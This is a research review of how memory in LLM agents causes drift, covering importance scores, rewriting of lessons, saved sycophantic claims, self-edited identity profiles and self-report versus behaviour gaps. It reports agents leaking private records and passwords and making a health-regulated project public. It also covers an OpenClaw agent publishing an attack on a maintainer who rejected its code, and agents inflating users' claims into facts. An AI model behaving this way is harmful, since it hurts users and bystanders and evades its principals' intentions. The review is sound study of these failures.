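Suppose two copies of the booking agent hold the same memories, but only one rates each memory and favours the highest-rated ones. If the copy without ratings stayed cautious longer, designers could solve much of the problem by removing the ratings. If both copies changed equally, the problem would be what the agents write down. People who think self-assigned scores entrench mistakes expect the first result. Herd's argument doesn't depend on scores, because a stored conclusion can change how an agent applies its goals however the agent came to recall it.

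A clean test would change only the scores. Most researchers have instead compared whole memory systems, which differ in several ways at once, or studied systems in which scores play little part.

### Memory designs over long runs

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared eight memory designs in a simulated office assistant that handled a long series of mostly unrelated messages. They wrote two streams of about 4,000 messages each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar, and took others from real Enron mailboxes. Even with no attacker, the assistant could bring up ordinary records in the wrong place. For example, when a diabetic patient asked about medication, it might pass on details of another patient's treatment.

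Counting violations over time can't show whether memory causes them. In one Enron mailbox, violations accumulated both for an agent with memory and for one without, and the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore used a "trigger-probe protocol". They let the agent build up memory from a stream of messages. After every 200 messages, they froze the memory and gave the agent the same 40 test messages, without storing its replies. Since the test messages stayed the same, a steady rise in violations should come from the growing memory.

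The same model also answered each test message without memory. A violation counted as memory-induced only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. The table gives approximate rates on the two synthetic streams for the designs with the clearest results. The first four share one range because the paper reports them as a group.

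| Design | What it recalls | Does the model rate importance? | Memory-induced violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | The most similar entries, however old | No | 30–50% |
| Generative Agents | Entries that score well on similarity, recency and importance | Yes | 30–50% |
| Self-controlled memory | Similar entries, often as summaries | No | 30–50% |
| MemTree | Similar entries and summaries, arranged in a tree | No | 30–50% |
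| Short-term memory | Only the latest entries | No | 10–20% |

The design with importance ratings ended in the same range as the one that uses similarity alone. If the ratings were the main cause of harm, similarity alone should have done clearly better. The main difference is between the designs that can retrieve old records and the one that can't, since an agent can't leak an old record about someone else if it never retrieves it.

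However, this comparison doesn't show that the ratings are harmless. The Generative Agents design also favours recent entries, which probably makes it safer and could offset harm from its ratings. Unlike the similarity-only design, it also writes reflections. Its importance ratings stay fixed, unlike those in *MEMOIR*. An agent that raised a memory's rating after each use might do worse, but none of the published rates are for such a design.

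On the medical stream, the Generative Agents design deteriorated fastest. Al-Tawaha and colleagues attribute this to broad retrieval combined with heavy use of summaries. But in their retrieval logs, the design scored only 0.15 on a scale from 0 (recalls only original text) to 1 (recalls mostly summaries). Summaries are therefore a doubtful explanation, and the importance ratings may have contributed.

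The rates are too high because the language model that judged the answers flagged many safe ones as violations. When people checked 855 pairs of answers, they confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had labelled memory-induced, and only 29% of those in the registrar stream. The judge wrongly flagged 17% of the safe answers that used memory, compared with 5% of the safe answers that didn't. By the human labels, memory still roughly doubled the number of unsafe answers in this sample, from 83 to 177 out of 855. The test messages had also already caused trouble for at least one design in a pilot run, so the rates don't show how often an office assistant would fail in ordinary use.

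Al-Tawaha and colleagues then shuffled the messages before building the memories. The upward trend mostly remained, even when they shuffled every message individually, although MemTree's rate dropped substantially. This seems to be evidence against entrenchment, in which the earliest accidents matter most, but averaging over 40 test messages could hide entrenchment. In the toy model with two equally good websites, luck determines which site wins each run, yet each site's average share across many runs stays at one half. It would be better to check whether agents given the same messages in different orders fail on different test messages.

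### Harm without a ranking

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, where memory consists of plain text files with no retrieval layer. The agent's memory held a note about a workflow it had carried out before, such as a health check that exposes passwords. The researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes about other work and asked the agent to run the workflow again.

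In all seven combinations of model and platform, violations became more common as the harmless notes accumulated, and no agent pointed out the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase and Claude Haiku 4.5 the largest. GPT-5.4's violations levelled off at two of the 20 tasks on OpenClaw and reached six on SecLaw.

Scores didn't determine which notes these agents saw, so they can't explain the increase in violations. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that safety instructions lose influence as the memory grows, and that routine notes about configuration files make passwords seem like ordinary content. Filling the memory with text about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would help separate these explanations. If violations rose just as much, the memory's length alone would explain the increase.

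### Importance ratings in coding agents

*Measure Before You Manage* (2026) moved the Generative Agents formula into an agent that repairs software. The agent ran on a model recorded as Claude Opus 4.8 and had to keep its working memory, which included source files and the output of its tools, within a limit. The score for each item was

score = 0.5 × recency + 3.0 × relevance + 2.0 × importance

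The rescaling and the 1-to-10 importance ratings worked as in the original design. For importance, the highest-rated item got two points more than the lowest-rated one. A lead of two thirds of the full range in relevance adds as much to an item's score. The ratings could therefore strongly affect what the agent saw.

The study compared six versions of the agent. One kept everything, one dropped the oldest items first, and one dropped the items the agent had requested least recently. Another used the score. The last two compressed items, one by a uniform rule based on age and the other by a rule that took account of their type. Only eight of the 24 tasks finished in all six versions, mostly because the memory limit stopped the others.

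The outcome was how often the agent repeated an identical tool call. Over the eight tasks, the version with importance ratings made three fewer repeated calls than the version that dropped the oldest items, an average of 0.375 fewer per task (95% confidence interval: 1.25 fewer to 0.375 more). This difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the rated version's differences from the other four limited versions. The ratings required 285 extra model calls, and runs took about 67 seconds longer on average than when the agent dropped the oldest items, partly because the agent took different steps.

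With eight tasks and one run of each, the study could have detected only a large effect. It also doesn't isolate the ratings, because the versions differed in how they shortened items and whether they could bring old ones back. The paper says this is not a score ablation, meaning a test that removes only the score. The memory lasted for one task, so a mistake in one task could not have carried over to the next. The study shows that importance ratings took time and had no detectable effect on repeated work, which does little to settle whether they cause drift.

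One published ablation removes an importance term. *EffGen* (2026), which describes a framework for agents built on small models, reports that performance fell by 14.8% without importance, 12.3% without recency and 11.2% without similarity. That system calculates importance with a fixed formula instead of having the model rate its own experience, and the ablation measured only performance. Still, the results suggest that removing scores could reduce performance even if it prevented some drift.

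### Rewriting as the cause

The rival explanation is that agents damage their memories by rewriting them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. The model then received the correct solutions one at a time and updated a set of written lessons after each. With these lessons in its prompt, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. The paper's results show that 54% is the success rate, although its abstract gives it as the failure rate.

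The solutions were correct, so bad experience can't explain the decline. The decline depended on how many separate updates the model made. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds.

Choosing puzzles that the model had already solved makes some decline likely by chance, because a few of those successes may have been lucky. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that the model had solved at least once without memory. Its average success rate was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The drop between the first round and the tenth isn't subject to this bias, because neither result influenced the choice of puzzles. So continued rewriting did damage the model's performance, although the first round may have done very little.

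Retrieval can't explain this result, because Zhang and colleagues put every stored lesson into the prompt. Some lessons may have had a kind of score, since the faulty entries Zhang and colleagues found included tautologies with 99 votes. But a high vote count couldn't push a better lesson out of the prompt. At most, it could have made the agent trust a lesson too much.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its lessons. The table shows how many puzzles it solved after 400 updates.

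| What the agent could do at each update | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Add and rewrite lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons only, with earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons only, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The full loss from writing lessons was 33.4 percentage points. Forbidding rewriting recovered 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier lessons recovered another 20.0. The agent lost the remaining 6.6 points when it first turned a solution into a lesson. In this sequence, the agent lost far more by reading its old lessons while writing new ones than by rewriting, which Zhang and colleagues call the most damaging single step. Changing the order of the restrictions might divide the loss differently.

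This kind of entrenchment can occur without a score. An early misreading of one puzzle influences the lesson from the next, and the agent sees both when it writes the third lesson. Deleting lessons helped, presumably because it removed some of these misreadings.

A single bad lesson can also do measurable harm. In a simulated online shop, one stored procedure led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying the product. When Zhang and colleagues removed only that procedure, the agent completed more purchases. The rest of the memory stayed the same, so this test isolates the procedure's effect, which comparisons of whole designs can't do.

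### How well raw records do

If rewriting is at fault, an agent that keeps its original records should do better. Zhang and colleagues compared full records of past tasks with three popular ways of turning them into lessons, using simulations of everyday apps and household chores. The raw records came first in five of the seven comparisons, but the method somewhat favoured them because the researchers tried several selections of records and counted the best. Both exceptions involved ACE, a method that maintains a growing playbook of advice. With Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, agents using ACE completed 74% of the app tasks, compared with 70% for those using the best selection of records.

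Agents also preferred raw records when they could choose. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, they quickly filled the space for original solutions and wrote few lessons. Agents that could only keep or delete solutions did as well as those that could also write lessons, and both generally did better than agents that had to turn everything into lessons.

More capable models still got worse when they managed their own memory. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that a general-purpose coding agent solved when it could freely inspect, revise and delete its memories.

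| Model | No memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models improved with memory at first, then lost some or all of the gain. Claude still ended ahead of where it had started, so accumulated memory isn't always worse than none. Prompt length doesn't seem to explain the losses, because padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points. None of these models is among the current leaders.

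In an online account of the study, Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent generates new text at every rewrite and then treats it as a record. Over many rewrites, the memory moves away from what happened and towards whatever the model tends to write in a lesson. One early lesson was to compute a measure such as the largest size and edit the objects that matched it. After 50 rounds, the lesson mentioned only an unspecified numeric attribute, which did not help the agent solve the puzzle.

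These are losses of skill, and memories about values might behave differently. But if the argument is right, the same model would pull every agent's notes towards the same typical wording. This would be the kind of restoring force that sceptics of drift expect. It would also gradually remove specific rules, such as the booking agent's spending limit, much as summaries of long conversations do.

### A user's claim becomes a fact

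An agent can also store something false because a user said it. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users on claims it would otherwise reject, normally ends with the conversation. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent writes the claim down. In one case, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right, and the agent records this as a preference. When the user asks in a new conversation for a guide to help clients clear cluttered rooms, the agent advises the clients to catalogue and keep everything.

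Mao and colleagues ran 1,600 such tasks on sixteen models in two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes-Agent. Each task began with a five-turn conversation containing the claim. The researchers then erased the conversation and asked three neutral questions in a fresh session, so the claim could carry over only through the agent's notes. Averaged across four types of failure, such as siding with the user or treating the claim as fact, later answers failed in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it hadn't.

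The agents decided what to save, so saving doesn't account for all of this 32.5-point gap. A model that finds a claim convincing is more likely both to save it and to repeat it later, even without a note. The gap narrowed to 28.4 points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, and to 25.3 points when they compared runs with the same combination of model and program.

Changing how the user phrased the claim gives a better test. In Hermes-Agent, the agent saved a claim in 23% of runs when the user presented it as an opinion and in 74% when the user presented it as a signed note to remember. Later answers sided with the user in 43% of runs with the opinion and 68% with the signed note. Only the agent's saved notes reached the second conversation, so the phrasing must have affected the later answers through those notes, provided the follow-up questions were equally difficult.

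Newer models failed much less often. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate was 70.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. For the latest models in four families, the rate was 16.8% without a saved claim and 40.8% with one. For their predecessors, it was 47.3% without and 75.9% with. Saving a claim therefore added 24 percentage points to the failure rate of the newer models and 29 to that of the older ones. Training has made models less likely to accept a doubtful claim, but saved claims still do nearly as much harm as before.

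The agents also changed the claims as they saved them. In 38.8% of runs, the agent stored the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning an opinion into a fact about the user's background. In 25.0%, it dropped any sign that the claim came from the user. The agents' later answers agreed most often with the claims that had been given more authority.

An agent relies too much on a promoted claim, just as it does on a memory with an inflated grade. Even without a number, the claim's wording has the same effect on trust that Asadolahi and colleagues describe for grades. Removing the memory's importance field would leave a phrase such as "the user's settled philosophy" in place. The distinction between score and text is therefore not completely sharp, because an agent can also express a rating in the text.

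Mao and colleagues also tested an agent running on MiniMax-M3 by leaving its notes unchanged but telling it to treat everything in its memory as unverified. On questions in the same field as the claim, its failure rate fell from 36.3% to 27.8% in Hermes-Agent and from 37.9% to 29.4% in OpenClaw. Both lower rates are close to those when the agent had saved nothing. The stored text was therefore harmful largely because the agent accepted it as true.

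### Changing the scores while the text stays the same

The closest thing to the missing experiment is *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents* (Hu, Su and colleagues, 2026). It adds an adjustable score to each stored memory and leaves the text alone. In the simplest version, every time the underlying search returns a memory, that memory becomes slightly harder to retrieve in future:

new score = original score × (1 − λ × n/(n + κ))

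Here n is the number of times the search has returned the memory, λ sets the largest possible penalty, and κ controls how fast the penalty grows. If λ is 0.5 and κ is 5, a memory returned five times loses a quarter of its score. In the toy model of habit, by contrast, each use makes the next one more likely.

With a simple keyword search over long conversations, the penalty on frequently returned memories improved retrieval by about 1.5 percentage points. The improvement disappeared when the researchers shuffled the penalties among the memories, or reversed them so that frequently returned memories gained priority. Later retrieval still improved when they froze the penalties after only a small part of the earlier questions. The text was identical in every test, so the results show that the assignment of scores to memories can affect what an agent finds.

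Rewarding popular memories, as a self-reinforcing agent would, therefore brought no benefit in this setting, but penalising them didn't always help either. On questions about group conversations, penalising memories by the simple count made answers less accurate in three of the five memory systems, by up to 1.1 points. Some memories come up often because they are good, and this method penalises them too. A version trained to spare useful memories improved accuracy in all five systems.

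The experiment leaves out the parts of the loop that matter most for drift. The scores come from retrieval counts or a trained program, not from the agent's opinion of its experiences. The program updates them from the search's original ranking, before penalties apply, so a memory can still be penalised after earlier penalties have removed it from the results. The agent only answers questions and never stores the results of its own actions. *When to Forget* (2026) removes feedback even more thoroughly by retrieving memories at random while it tests whether scores converge on the memories' true worth.

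In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) tested six agents that each read one passage and could consult each other before revising their answers. Only two of the passages contained useful evidence. Each agent's selection program used the correct answers to learn scores for how useful the other agents had been. For a second set of questions, the program started with no scores, the learned scores, or the learned scores shuffled among the other agents.

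With the learned scores, agents running on Qwen3-32B consulted another agent with useful evidence 4.9 percentage points more often than agents starting without scores, and agents on Gemma 4 31B did so 4.1 points more often. But the quality of their final answers showed no clear change. Shuffling the scores made Qwen's choices of which agent to consult worse, but the result for Gemma was uncertain, partly because about a third of the scores for useful agents ended up on another useful agent. A score can therefore change what an agent consults without noticeably changing what it does. Researchers studying drift who recorded only which memories an agent recalled could mistake a change in what it reads for a change in its values.

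The best evidence on self-assigned scores still comes from Asadolahi and colleagues, whose correction method improved accuracy by changing only the stored grades. No published experiment seems to shuffle or freeze an agent's own ratings of importance or liking while keeping the text the same, and then track what the agent favours or refuses.

The available comparisons show that scores aren't necessary for harm. Agents became less careful when their memories were plain text files, lost skills even when they could see every lesson, and repeated users' claims that they had saved in their notes. So an agent with the same memories but no scores would probably still have such problems. It is unknown whether the agent would have them less often, but the Generative Agents and similarity-only designs had similar results, which gives little reason to expect a large difference.

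An experiment on this question would need two stages, because scores affect both what an agent recalls and what it later writes. In the first, researchers would shuffle the ratings in a finished memory store to see how much they influence the next decision. In a running agent, though, a different decision produces a different record, so two copies that began with the same text would soon have different memories. Holding the text fixed would prevent the divergence that the entrenchment argument predicts. In the second stage, researchers would therefore let copies run freely from the same starting store, some with their own ratings and some with shuffled ones, and compare their behavior on fixed tests.

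## Whether a changed self-description means changed conduct

An agent that can edit its identity profile leaves a written record of what it claims to value. Comparing two versions of the profile is much easier than testing behaviour over months, but it is useful for detecting drift only if the text and the conduct change together. The booking agent could add a promise to respect the firm's budget and go on buying as before, or it could stop asking about large purchases while the rule that requires it to ask stays in the file.

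### Agents that revise their own values

*MicroVerse* is the closest study of such revisions. Its 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, share a simulated desert and die if they run out of water. Each plays a written character, such as a teacher looking for her lost pupils or a poisoner for hire. Four characters are deeply helpful, four helpful but pragmatic, six neutral, four self-interested and seven ruthless. At every step, each agent's prompt includes its character's original profile, which stays fixed, and a second copy that the agent may revise.

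Agents write their own memories and rate each one from 1 to 10 for importance. The rating guide gives a 7 to a genuine moral choice, a 9 to coming to the edge of a core limit, and a 10 to betraying or upholding a central value. For everyday recall, the agent picks entries from an index rather than ranking them by rating. But as in the 2023 town, the agent reflects once its ratings add up to a threshold. The program then shows it a selection of high-rated memories while it decides whether to revise its profile, so an agent that rates its moral struggles highly will probably read more about them when it reflects. This could affect its stated values, although the researchers varied only the threshold and not the ratings.

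The simulation had three 40-step runs, each with a different threshold. Every five steps, the program saved every agent's current profile, even if the agent had not changed it, so the record also covers periods without revisions.

| Reflection threshold | Agents that revised their profile | Average step of first revision | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 of 25 | 18.6 | 12 |
| 80 | 2 of 25 | 27.0 | 17 |
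| 150 | 1 of 25 | 35.0 | 10 |

Lower thresholds gave agents more chances to revise. To reach 150 within 40 steps, an agent has to record memories worth an average of 3.75 points per step, while reaching 40 takes only one point per step. More revisions at lower thresholds are therefore expected, but there were too few revisions to confirm the effect. If the six revisions at the lowest and highest thresholds had been distributed at random among the fifty agents in those two groups, at least five would have fallen in the low-threshold group about 9% of the time. More agents also died at the highest threshold, which left fewer able to revise.

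The runs provide even less evidence about the direction of change. The ruthless characters had a net gain of two limits that protect others at threshold 40, two at 80 and none at 150. Across all three runs, 67 of the 75 profiles never changed, so stated values were fairly stable in this setting, at least for 40 steps.

### Promises against self-deception

A separate pilot, with nine runs of up to 300 steps and a threshold of 60, produced many more revisions. Its agents added 111 moral limits, which the researchers later sorted by theme. Self-deception was the most common theme, with 27 limits (24%). For example, an exiled negotiator called Seraveth added "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

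The prompts never mention self-deception, so the agents didn't copy the idea from their instructions. But in her original profile, Seraveth already trusted no one fully, least of all herself, so her new limit may just develop the character she started with.

In one run, a water trader called Hale changed its self-description considerably while its conduct stayed much the same. It revised its profile five times, distinguished real change from mere "reorganization", and finally described itself as capable of self-deception, but it completed no trades in that time. In six of the other eight runs, Hale died before it could reflect, so this history is not typical even of Hale.

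Counting edits can also exaggerate moral change. In one pilot run, the ruthless characters gained a net nine limits. After the researchers merged close paraphrases and sorted the rest by content, the net gain in limits that protect others was one. The sorting relied on keywords and one person's corrections, so even the smaller figure is provisional.

A ruthless character may add a limit protecting others for at least three reasons. Water shortages may have changed its outlook. Claude's training to be helpful and harmless may have influenced how it played the role. Or the prompt, which shows an old and a current self side by side, may have suggested that a change was expected, although other instructions discouraged change by telling the agents that most reflections change nothing.

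Running the same desert scenario without assigned characters would help separate these explanations. If agents in that run wrote the same kinds of limits, those limits would probably come from the model and the setting rather than from anything that happened to a ruthless character. The researchers have not run this control. They also used only one model, and another might write quite different promises.

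The simulation doesn't enforce the agents' limits, and it logs every action, so in principle one could check whether an agent that renounced violence then attacked others less often. The researchers report no such comparison and say that a revised limit is not evidence of changed conduct. The threshold runs produced only eight revisions, so the researchers would have had little to compare.

### A suspected case outside the laboratory

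OpenClaw agents can make similar revisions with real consequences. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) notes that they can edit both SOUL.md and their own operating instructions.

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh rejected the code, and the agent published an 1,100-word attack on him. Shambaugh's account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, includes the text of the agent's SOUL.md, which its anonymous operator later supplied. The file described the agent as a programming god, with instructions to champion free speech and not to stand down when it was right. But it also had a section called "The Only Real Rule", which prohibited behaving obnoxiously and leaking private information. The attack broke the rule against obnoxious behaviour but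 fitted several other lines, so the file alone was a poor basis for predicting it.

Shambaugh's account doesn't establish that the agent's personality drifted, though other researchers have cited the case as documented personality drift. He puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. Even if the agent acted without direction, drift is only one possible explanation. The operator may have written a combative file from the start, or the agent may have made it combative through repeated edits. Shambaugh suspects a mixture of the two.

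Some evidence suggests that the agent edited the file itself. OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to update it, many of the lines read like typical AI writing, and the operator didn't know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and may have picked up ideas there. But several lines contain spelling mistakes that look human, and the file included an instruction for the agent to tell its user about any edit.

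The Shamblog reports that the attack came 8 hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. This suggests that an agent was at work, but it does not show who had shaped the agent's file. Shapira and colleagues found that their own OpenClaw agents rarely acted on their own initiative unless someone explicitly set them up to. Rathbun's operator, however, had told the agent to schedule its own work and answer comments without asking.

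Shambaugh asked for the edit history of SOUL.md, which would show who wrote each line, but no such history is public. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so a change in the agent's behaviour could have come from a different model. Even a complete history would not show whether the edits caused the attack. Someone could test this by giving one model the default file and the final file, rejecting its code many times under each, and comparing the number of attacks.

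### How strongly a profile steers an agent

There is better evidence that changing SOUL.md can change what an agent does. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Five used the same model and differed only in SOUL.md. The agent with the default file averaged 92 words per post or comment, one instructed to speak rarely averaged 9, and one with an explanatory personality averaged 261. An agent designed to be contrary used about three times as many phrases of disagreement per sentence as the default agent.

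Changing the model instead of the file affected length less, with averages between 92 and 216 words. But the five agents were instructed at each session to follow their SOUL.md personality, which probably strengthened the file's effect. The researchers also made the personalities as different as possible, whereas an agent that edits its own file might change only a line or two. Length is also a matter of style, so an agent could become far more talkative without becoming more willing to spend a user's money.

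Wilson and colleagues gave none of their agents permission to edit SOUL.md, because of the Rathbun case. Their experiment therefore shows what happens when people change a profile, not whether agents would make such changes themselves.

### Notes from overworked agents

An agent can also pass on an attitude without changing its profile. In Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro summarise technical documents as members of an imaginary team. In half of the 3,680 sessions, a manager accepted the work quickly and gave clear feedback. In the rest, the manager rejected adequate work through five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong. Pay, the manager's tone and the threat of replacement also varied. Afterwards, the agents rated how much they agreed with political statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

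After the repetitive work, all three models expressed less faith in the system they worked under. Pay and the manager's tone made little difference. The shifts were only about 2–5% of the scale. Claude's largest effect was 0.6 standard deviations, which sounds bigger because its answers varied so little. A shift of 5% of the six-point range, or 0.3 points, would imply a standard deviation of only 0.5 points.

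Some of the shift could be reasonable. An agent whose work is repeatedly rejected without a reason has grounds to think its manager is arbitrary. It has learned nothing about society as a whole, yet agreement that society needs radical restructuring increased the most.

In a smaller follow-up, each agent wrote a two- or three-paragraph note to a future copy of itself that would work in a different setting. One Gemini agent told its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice". New agents then received the notes and did the easy version of the work. On average, those with notes from overworked agents still showed the shift in attitudes. The researchers describe this result as preliminary. They tested only one handover, so it is unclear whether the shift would fade or grow if each agent wrote a note for the next.

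The notes described working conditions and rarely mentioned politics, yet they changed the political opinions of the agents that read them. A review of an agent's stored text can therefore miss a change in attitude even when that text caused it.

These findings concern only what agents say. The researchers think that an agent with less faith in the system might do less work or even sabotage it, but they have left testing this to later experiments. They also found signs that some agents knew they were in a study.

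### Do models act as they describe themselves?

Stated attitudes would be more informative if they reliably predicted behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked eleven models about their intentions and then gave them tasks that measured risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. They repeated this under 54 combinations of settings for each model and calculated the correlation between answers and behaviour. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one rises as the other falls.

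When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.40 for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, about as high as in studies of people. For implicit bias, it was −0.59, meaning that models gave more stereotyped responses in the runs where they had expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. An agent that writes a firm promise into its profile could therefore be more likely to break it in some areas.

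The correlation also varied greatly between models. Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran every MicroVerse agent, had the highest average, at 0.75, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged −0.53. If Haiku's result carries over to the desert, the agents there may have acted on their revised limits more faithfully than agents running most other models would. If another model made the same revisions, they might be a poor guide to its conduct.

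When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, a model's answers still predicted its behaviour for implicit bias and honesty, but not for sycophancy. Kocielnik and colleagues explain this by arguing that training largely fixes a model's implicit bias, so it hardly changes between conversations. Sycophancy, they argue, depends on the prompt, so the earlier answers affected it only while they remained in the model's context.

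An agent sees its identity profile in every session, which should help it act on the profile. But general descriptions affect behaviour much less than specific intentions do. In the same-conversation test, scores on a standard personality questionnaire correlated at only 0.06 to 0.07 with the three behaviours. Assigning personas made models' self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not make their behaviour match those reports. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, found that prompting models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-rated agreeableness but had no detectable effect on their sycophancy.

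A revised line is therefore more likely to affect conduct if it names an action. Hale's original limit does this by forbidding it to seize by force what it can sell. The phrase "capable of self-deception" names no specific action, and neither do many of the 27 new limits about self-deception. So the most common kind of revision in MicroVerse may be one of the least likely to change what an agent does.

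Comparisons between models give even less reason to trust self-descriptions. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a questionnaire about typical chatbot habits, such as refusing too often, and had people rate samples of each model's behaviour. The average correlation between the self-reports and the human ratings was 0.09. Wordiness was the partial exception, at 0.40. Wordiness also changed most clearly when Wilson and colleagues edited SOUL.md, so their results may overstate how well profiles usually predict conduct.

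Contreras also found that models' self-reports of responsiveness agreed more closely with ratings by other language models (0.53) than with ratings by people (0.18). If a language model rates whether an agent behaves as its profile describes, a favorable rating may partly reflect assumptions the two models share.

### Conduct that changes while the profile stays the same

An agent can also change its behaviour without revising anything it has written about itself. Dabas and colleagues tested this with 105 invented work tasks in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. The agent's memory described the user's habits in private life, and the agent had to choose settings for a professional tool. For example, an agent that remembers that a user skims novels might set the check of a large product catalogue to "quick" instead of "comprehensive", even though the user's reading habits are no reason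 to check the catalogue less carefully.

With such memories, 38–83% of important settings changed for the worse, compared with 5–12% with neutral memories of similar length and detail. Having personal memories therefore explains little of the effect by itself.

The researchers had a language model rewrite each task over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, so these rates show a bad case rather than a typical one. Some of the effect also came from wording shared by memories and tasks, such as a memory about "economy" flights and a tool with an "economy" setting. When the researchers swapped memories between tasks to remove such overlaps, the increase over neutral memories fell from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4.

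How memory systems store preferences can add to the problem. Systems such as Mem0 often dropped the personal context and kept the preference as a general rule. A note that the user likes short novels might become one that the user prefers speed, and the agent could no longer tell that the preference was about reading.

Real tools have settings of this kind too. Dabas and colleagues scanned 6,062 public tools for agents and flagged 608 as vulnerable. They then tried to cause drift in copies of 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others. In one case, the agent made public a private project whose code was subject to health-privacy rules.

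To see how memories have this effect, the researchers examined the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, the internal numbers that the model computes as it processes text. They filled in each tool call up to the setting in question, so that the model's next token would decide its value. They then recorded the activations when the instructions explicitly told the model to be, for instance, impatient, and again when the instructions told it to be the opposite. The average difference between the two is a vector v that points towards impatience. A memory's effect in that direction is

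π = (a − a₀) · v / |v|

where a is the activation with the memory, a₀ is the activation without it, and |v| is the length of v. Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. If v is (3, 4), which has length 5, and a memory changes the activation by (2, 1), then π is (6 + 4)/5, or 2. A positive value means that the memory moved the model towards impatience.

For all five habits, the biased memories moved the model further in this direction than the neutral ones did. In 66 cases where a memory had changed the setting, the researchers then pushed the activations the other way. This restored the correct value in 49 cases, which is good evidence that the direction helps cause the drift. A stray fact about the user therefore affects the model much as an order to behave in a certain way would.

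The memories also drew the model's attention away from the task and the tool's description, especially when the memories shared words with the setting. Replacing those words with synonyms reduced the excess drift only from 0.33 to 0.24, so most of it doesn't depend on shared wording.

In these tests, the stored text described the user and contained nothing about the agent's values. Someone who compared the agent's identity profile before and after would have found no change, even though the agent had become less careful.

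### Recalling a preference and acting on it

Agents also fail in the opposite way, stating a preference correctly when asked but not acting on it. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) gave 16 systems conversations that revealed 1,000 preferences of invented users. It tested each preference twice, in separate sessions. One test asked for the preference directly, for example by asking whether the user had any seasonal allergies. The other set a task where the preference mattered, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning the preference. The agent passed the second test if a language model judged that the agent's answer took the preference into account better than the answer the agent's underlying model gave without memory.

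The main measure is the share of correctly recalled preferences that the agent also acted on. The best systems scored about two-thirds. GPT-4o-mini scored 16.3% with the whole history in its prompt and 54.6% when Mem0 selected and condensed the memories. Agents were worst at acting on preferences about health, where a mistake could do the most harm.

Feng and colleagues then looked at 722 cases in which the agent with Mem0 had recalled a preference but not acted on it. They gave it the original conversation, and if that didn't help, they stated the preference outright. The conversation was enough in 30.7% of cases, so the problem there was retrieval. In another 53.0%, the agent succeeded only with the plain statement, so it had failed to work out the preference from the conversation. In the remaining 16.2%, it ignored even the plain statement.

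These figures give a rough estimate of how often an agent would ignore a line in its own profile. Across three versions of the test, the agent recalled about 1,809 preferences and failed to act on 722 of them, or 40%. When the preferences were stated outright, it still ignored about 117, or 6% of the 1,809, assuming it would have acted on all the others. A profile is always in the prompt and states its limits plainly, so 6% may be the better estimate.

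The estimate is probably too low for most profiles, because the agent in the test saw one clear preference that was relevant to the task. A profile may have dozens of lines, many of them vague. But GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

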